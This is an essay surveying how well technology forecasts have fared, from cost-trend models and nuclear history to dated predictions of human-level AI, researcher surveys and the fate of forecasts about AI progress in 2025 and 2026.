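Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no decline in accuracy for longer-range forecasts. The success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20 years. Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The scoring rule also allows a window of 18 years for a 30-year forecast but only six for a ten-year forecast, so similar success rates don't mean that the dates were equally precise.

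### An easier test

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much better record. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each had come true, with partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

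The overall score is high largely because the test was easy. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or tried one in operation. If somebody in 1995 had predicted a robot scout for 2020 and an army had one in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the robot came 15 years early. The list also includes opposite predictions about electromagnetic guns, one of which was almost certain to count as true. The 89 percent figure comes from an even easier test, which a prediction passed if it pointed towards research that had advanced and remained active.

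Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation. A forecaster who correctly named ten minor weapons but missed the most important one would get a perfect score. Anyone worried about a surprise such as superintelligence would care most about the missed one.

Fye and colleagues reached the same result as Albright using different forecasts and tests, which strengthens the case that information technology is easier to predict than other fields. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, which belongs to this field. If Albright is right about the cause, the advantage comes from having a steady trend to extend, and it would disappear for any question the trend doesn't answer.

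### Why the records are hard to score

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts. He was disappointed with what he could learn from it and from earlier studies (Muehlhauser, 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is or what the machines would have to do. A 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easier to score because anyone can check it against population figures. But even some precise forecasts are hard to check, because governments stop collecting the relevant statistics or change their definitions. Researchers usually drop the forecasts they can't score,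 so the rest may not be typical.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but far too confident if they gave each one 95 percent.

A success rate also means little unless we know how difficult the questions were, because a forecaster can get everything right by predicting only the obvious. The best comparison would be with a simple method applied to the same questions at the same time, such as extending the latest trend in a straight line, but hardly anyone recorded such forecasts. Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the random-guess baselines used by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins.

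He also doubts that past forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate, because most long-range studies included no plan to check the results. The forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters avoided many of these problems, but most of their questions covered only the next one to six months. Their results are therefore little help in judging whether anyone can forecast an invention 20 years away.

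Without good records, people tend to argue from anecdotes, and they remember striking failures much better than dull successes. A popular example is a *New York Times* article from October 1903, which suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. As *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out, the Wright brothers flew about two months later. The story shows that a confident dismissal can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

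### How predictable are costs?

The best evidence that technological progress can be predicted comes from what products cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected historical costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and beer. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log p(t + 1) = log p(t) + μ + shock.

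p(t) is the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks are random, with a standard deviation of K. Their effects persist because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the past m years and extend it. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost after τ years is

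K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which grows with every year of the forecast. Solar panels had a K of about 0.15. With 20 years of data, the variance at ten years is 0.0225 × 15, or about 0.34. Its square root is 0.58, so the forecast cost is typically wrong by a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. At 20 years, the typical error is a factor of 2.6.

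Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from many past dates. Each forecast used only the previous six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, and they compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, seemingly because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the correlation to make it match. In that version, the typical errors in the solar example are a factor of 2.2 at ten years and 3.6 at 20.

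These errors are large, but the forecasts are still useful. Solar panels have been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, so a forecaster would expect them to cost 37 percent as much after ten years. With a typical error, the actual cost would be between 17 and 80 percent of the starting cost. The forecaster would have the direction right and a rough idea of the size of the change.

Dates are less certain. Dividing the typical error in the logarithm of the price by the yearly drift gives roughly the error in years. For solar panels this is 0.78/0.10, or about eight years, so a price that the trend puts ten years away could easily arrive eight years early or late. Solar panels are noisier than most technologies that improve at that speed. Technologies in the sample that got at least 10 percent cheaper a year had yearly noise a little smaller than their yearly improvement, which makes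 the typical error four or five years for a date ten years away. A faster trend doesn't help much, because the technologies that improved fastest were also the noisiest.

Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 technologies that had clearly become cheaper and dropped the other 13. That made sense for their purpose, but a forecaster in the 1950s couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar panels found their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. By 2013, solar panels cost less than a two-thousandth of their 1956 price, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

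Another popular method, Wright's law, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. It helps little when a trend breaks. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared its errors with those from extending a trend over time and found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Most of the technologies in the sample came from industries with several competing firms, so decentralised development can produce a steady trend. This is what we would expect if many small advances average out. But the model uses only past costs, so we can't use it to test whether competition made the trends steadier.

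The model also can't predict when somebody will invent a product, because there are no costs to plot until the product exists. In 1930, for example, forecasters had no solar panel prices from which to predict when the first panel would appear. Forecasters can use this kind of evidence to predict the price of computing power or the cost of running a model with a given ability, but they can't apply it directly to the arrival of superintelligence, which has no price history.

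### Nuclear energy and the first success

Nuclear energy is the usual example of an invention that surprised the leading experts. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech, was annoyed by it, and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split other atoms.

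Rutherford was right that firing particles at atoms one at a time used far more energy than it released, but he mistakenly ruled out methods that nobody had thought of yet. He may have been less dismissive in private, as he had reportedly advised a British official to keep an eye on the subject. The case is a good reason to distrust experts who say that something can't happen because current methods won't achieve it. It is rather odd evidence of how accurate forecasts typically are, since the prediction helped to provoke the discovery.

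Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb but couldn't predict when it would be built. He spent years looking for an element that would sustain a chain reaction and had almost given up by December 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* observes that Szilard couldn't have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, partly because the date depended on a decision nobody had yet made, to spend about $2 billion on building one during a war. The timing of AI also depends on how much companies and governments choose to spend.

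Enrico Fermi's case is more disputed. In early 1939, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi answered ten percent. Less than four years later, he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor.

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord have used this story to argue that even leading experts may not see a breakthrough coming. Critics reply that it doesn't show Fermi's ten percent estimate was wrong, because events with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. The outcome is some evidence against his estimate, since someone who had said 90 percent would have given it nine times the probability. But a single event can't settle whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

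Those who side with Ord and Yudkowsky answer that the exact number matters less than how little Fermi knew. The person best placed to judge whether a reactor was possible lacked the most important facts less than four years before he built one. They add that hardly anyone takes "remote possibility" to mean ten percent, so the public could have been misled even if Fermi's estimate was sensible. Rabi argued at the time that ten percent isn't remote if it means we might die of it.

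Both sides have a point, but Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when somebody would achieve one. Physicists could also test the main uncertainty quickly. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, which made a chain reaction look much more likely. No known experiment would reduce the uncertainty about superintelligence in the same way. The case therefore supports taking a ten percent chance seriously and asking experts for numbers more than it supports any particular view of how soon superintelligence will come.

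### The first Soviet bomb

Forecasts can be wrong even when forecasting should be easier because someone has already shown that the technology works. After 1945, American officials knew that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly how to build one, so they only had to estimate how long the Soviet Union would need. In July 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought that the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum written three weeks later still gave the old dates.

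Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, did better. They warned in 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had suggested the Soviets might take as long as 20 years. With guesses so far apart, someone was likely to be close, and officials couldn't be sure in advance whom to believe.

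The Soviet bomb was the work of a single state project, so decentralisation did not cause the CIA's mistake. American analysts underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could get and how much Soviet spies had learned, both of which the Soviet government kept secret. The closest comparison in AI is with estimates of how far a secretive company or a rival country has got, since there too somebody knows the answer and is hiding it. But the Soviet test was easier to detect than a newly trained AI model is. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within a week of the test, whereas a new model leaves nothing similar for outsiders to collect.

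## How have dated predictions of human-level AI turned out?

Nobody has built AGI yet, so every prediction that it would exist by now has failed. This would be true however good the forecasters were. A forecast that puts AGI too late can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives, so for now the only mistakes anyone can count are forecasts that put it too early.

### The famous dates

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
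|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so roughly the 1990s | Missed |
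| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI, with a 50 percent chance | 2028 | Open |

In a 1957 speech, Simon and Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. The best known is that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and they thought most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997,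 40 years after the speech.

When a computer scientist asked Simon about it by email a year later, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a point about what computers would eventually do, but chess took four times as long as he had predicted. Deep Blue also could do nothing except play chess, although some early researchers had believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought.

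Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of many early predictions and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He may have meant that machines could do all work but wouldn't always be worth using. Whichever he meant, machines in 1980 could do far less than he predicted.

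Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. The boldest prediction attributed to him is probably not his. Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine as intelligent as an average person in "from three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways too, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggesting that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was nearly ready to explore the Moon.

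Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives the range in the table. In 1962 he guessed 1978. He made his famous statement about the twentieth century in 1965, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from 1979 to 1994.

Moravec, a roboticist, estimated when computers would match the brain's raw power. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with his estimate of ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. If the brain does 10^15 operations a second, as Cotra assumed, the fastest supercomputer reached that level in 2008. By that measure, Moravec's hardware forecast was good, but human-level AI didn't arrive with the hardware. He had allowed much more time for intelligent robots.

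Vinge gave a range of specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. A forecaster who always says "within thirty years" can never be proved wrong. In a 2003 note, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge wrote that he still found the range reasonable.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has stuck to one date for even longer. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes his "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing himself had predicted a 30 percent pass rate by 2000. By 2025, language models could pass five-minute versions, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the question requires two-hour interviews. Wikipedia's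 *Technological singularity* gives his date for the Singularity as around 2045.

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his forecast in one of the interviews about AI that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. It is the only forecast in the table with an exact probability.

### How many researchers were optimists?

Most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about timetables. Some eminent people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 workshop that launched AI, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, said he was "not at all converted" in a 1961 debate with Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of AI. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published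 a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had studied AI for less than 15 hours at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits that this is hard to judge in hindsight.

By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had become cautious. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years" and needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". One search of the literature found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. Another wave of excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. We can therefore learn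 little about forecasts of human-level AI from the disappointment that followed.

The best evidence that many researchers expected a long wait is a 1972 poll reported by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. It surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, but Michie said little about how they were chosen. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists how many chose each answer when asked how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence.

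| Answer | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost all later surveys gave shorter waits, typically 30 to 40 years. Some of Michie's experts may have rounded up from 35 years because they had so few options. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of their answers could still have come true. The 50 years ran out in 2022, so now only the 26 experts (41 percent) who chose the longest wait can still be right.

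These 63 answers outnumber the other known predictions from before 1980 by more than five to one. The early optimists were a minority among the researchers whose views are on record.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's study is the best-known attempt to judge AI forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. If a forecaster predicted only superintelligence, or only AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

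Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor. Experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody gets any feedback on a date for AGI. The predicted dates did disagree widely, often by 50 years. The most popular were 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A common explanation is that a date this far ahead makes the forecaster's work seem important, with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

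They also tested a theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die, only 12 fell within five years of that date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which analyses a cleaned version of the collection, found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (r = −0.017).

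Armstrong and Sotala claimed that 62 predictions by experts looked almost identical to 33 by non-experts, so expertise seemed to add nothing. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. They had apparently misread a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how forecasters arrived at their dates. It seems to have marked experts who relied on intuition, along with non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who gave reasons would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good all appeared in both groups.

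Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In the cleaned collection, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. But these medians come from only 13, 16 and six predictions respectively. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that AGI researchers may predict earlier dates because they know more about AGI, or because people who were already optimistic chose to work on it. Most forecasts from 2026 are closer to the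 AGI researchers' date than to the others, which mildly supports that group's predictions.

The correction therefore removed the evidence that experts are no better than anyone else, but it provided no evidence that they are better. The cluster of dates changed little, and Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else".

Most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so this cluster can't show that AI is always 20 years away, though people often take it as proof. The predictions also came from a small circle. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed. Michie's experts gave a median of 50 years, which doesn't fit the 20-year pattern.

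### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer a date, but for decades they had other problems. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the participants in most of them either weren't mainly AI scientists or were mainly AGI researchers and enthusiasts. Three larger surveys then covered people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

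| Survey | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do all tasks | Even odds that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for all occupations first moved later by 28 years and then earlier by 48.

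Both questions required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Yet the two dates were between 69 and 104 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that, before the question about occupations, they asked respondents when machines could replace surgeons, truck drivers and other workers, and had them name one of the last jobs to be automated. This may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

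Another difference in wording had a smaller effect. Half the respondents received a probability and named a year, while the other half received a year and named a probability. In 2023, answers from people who named a year put a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, in about 2040. Answers from people who named a probability put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extending that rate of progress. The median result was 19 years, or about 2042. Researchers in the same field gave answers in the same month that ranged from 2040 to 2116, depending on the question.

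Researchers' forecasts for near and distant milestones are also hard to reconcile. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which they expected machines to master all tasks moved 14 years earlier, but the expected dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in both surveys moved later.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the curve-fitting and averaging behind these dates require judgement, which adds some uncertainty. The same researchers are also rarely surveyed twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) matched only 49 people's answers with their answers from three years earlier. Some of the movement between surveys could therefore come from changes in who replied, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the conferences they added in 2023 had similar views to the rest.

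When a question is repeated word for word, the change in the answers is more informative than any of the dates, because the wording affects both rounds in much the same way. The 13-year shift is good evidence that researchers had become more optimistic, but much weaker evidence that 2047 is the right date.

### What a missed deadline shows

People remember bold predictions more than cautious ones. Histories of AI quote Simon on chess, but hardly anyone quotes the 26 computer scientists who told Michie that AI would take more than 50 years. People with exciting opinions are also more likely to publish them. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were roughly a decade later, although individual comparisons ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later.

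Public predictions can misrepresent what researchers expect if only those who expect AGI soonest make them. Suppose 100 researchers expect AGI at dates spread evenly between 10 and 110 years from now, and only the ten with the earliest dates say so in public. The median public prediction is 15 years, while the median among all 100 researchers is 60. If AGI doesn't exist after 20 years, every public prediction has failed, but the other 90 researchers could still be right.

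Even a genuine miss may be only weak evidence against the forecaster's judgement. If by "more probable than not" Good meant 60 percent, he gave himself a 40 percent chance of being wrong about the twentieth century. A sceptic who had put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine at 10 percent would have been 90 percent confident that none would appear. The outcome favours the sceptic by only a little over two to one. Simon and Newell's chess prediction failed more seriously, because they expressed no such doubt about it.

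The early failures do count against anyone who reasons as the early optimists did. Simon and Newell had a few programs that worked on small problems, and they assumed that programs would soon solve harder ones. By the 1980s this reasoning was called the "first-step fallacy". Anyone who predicts a date for AGI from an impressive demonstration risks the same mistake today. Forecasters who extend a measured trend have a better argument, though Moravec's case shows that they can be right about the trend and still not know when AGI will come.

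Armstrong and Sotala explain this with a distinction between grind and insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind, meaning progress that takes only work and money, but not progress that needs a new idea. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They saw no way to estimate when that would happen, beyond guessing from the problem's age that a proof probably wasn't close, and it took another 14 years. A forecast based on computing power treats AGI as grind, so the forecaster needs to show that no new ideas are necessary. They found that many forecasters in their collection had not done this.

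## Did forecasters foresee the progress of 2025 and 2026?

Since 2022, several large groups of forecasters have made precise forecasts of what AI would be able to do within a few years, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the general public, while company leaders tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

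### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 have answers so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had thought the AI results that occurred were unlikely.

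| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

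The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. General caution about new technology therefore doesn't fully explain their mistake about AI.

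Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

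### A panel of 339 experts

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers five or six new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The respondents were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one.

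The experts who answered weren't typical of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the risks of AI, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of those who answered. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight than others to correct for this, but the results hardly changed.

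On most questions, panellists give a middle estimate and a range. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Compared with the experts, the public generally expected slower progress and superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Economists, computer scientists and people who work in the industry gave very similar answers, so working close to the technology seems to have made little difference to their forecasts.

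### Forecasts and outcomes side by side

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compares the panel's forecasts with his own and those of company leaders. The table combines his figures with the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with known answers) | Experts 75%, public 50%, by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
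| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd 23% by the end of 2026; the panel's groups lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
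| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecasts became outdated almost immediately. The panel answered that question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

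The FrontierMath comparison is less exact than it looks. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Forecasters in 2025 were predicting scores on a test that could mark a right answer wrong, and the corrections may explain part of the later rise. They can hardly explain all of it, since AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early. Only 23 percent of the experts had expected a score of 90 percent or more by 2030.

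Forecasters may not have underestimated the growth in AI's use at work. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that AI was assisting with 2 percent of American work hours in late 2024, but the researchers behind that figure later revised it to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, with a midpoint of 4.1. A forecaster who said 4 percent for the end of 2025 was predicting that use would double. If 4.1 and 5.7 percent are comparable, use grew by only about 40 percent. In that case, the forecasts were too low because the starting figure was too low, and forecasters overestimated the growth.

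### Forecasters who were close

Not everyone underestimated the pace of progress. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey about the coming year that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents followed AI closely, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

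The forecasters predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 40 percent, and it was 40.7. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were 13 percentage points too low on using a computer and 20 points too low on hacking, but seven points too high on fixing software bugs. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so some of them knew that the best FrontierMath score had already risen from 2 to 24 percent.

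Some forecasts were also too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters' combined estimate was a score of 66 percent, about 25 points above the result.

Even the AI Digest respondents badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that with the correct figure and the highest growth rate respondents commonly mentioned, they would still have predicted only about $19 billion. The companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which almost nobody had thought likely.

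### Mathematics

Forecasters' worst mistakes were about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, this time with 1,580 participants (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

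The LEAP experts had come closer. In 2025, they gave AI a median 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. A quarter of them gave it at least a 50 percent chance by 2030. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel on other questions, gave it 7 percent by the end of 2027.

A few people did expect it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon do mathematics at this level, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. The blogger jessicata correctly marked this prediction false in a yearly review of predictions on the forum LessWrong. But McLau was only about eight months early, and scoring predictions only as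 right or wrong doesn't show how much closer he was than the typical researcher.

Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to expect a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Forecasters could track AI's rising scores on the first kind of problem each year, but they had no similar trend to extend for the second, because the number of Millennium problems solved by AI stayed at zero until the first solution. The scores were useful evidence of when that solution might come, but nobody knew how high they had to be before AI could find one.

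### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took a bigger risk than most forecasters by describing the next few years in detail. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues checked the scenario and concluded that events had moved at about 70 to 90 percent of its pace.

Counting from publication in April 2025, this means that the real August of 2026 resembled the scenario's spring or early summer of 2026. At the same pace, the superintelligence that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and combining so many different events into a single figure takes a lot of judgement. Even so, by this measure the scenario was only a little too fast, though many people considered it wildly aggressive when it came out. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where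 the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

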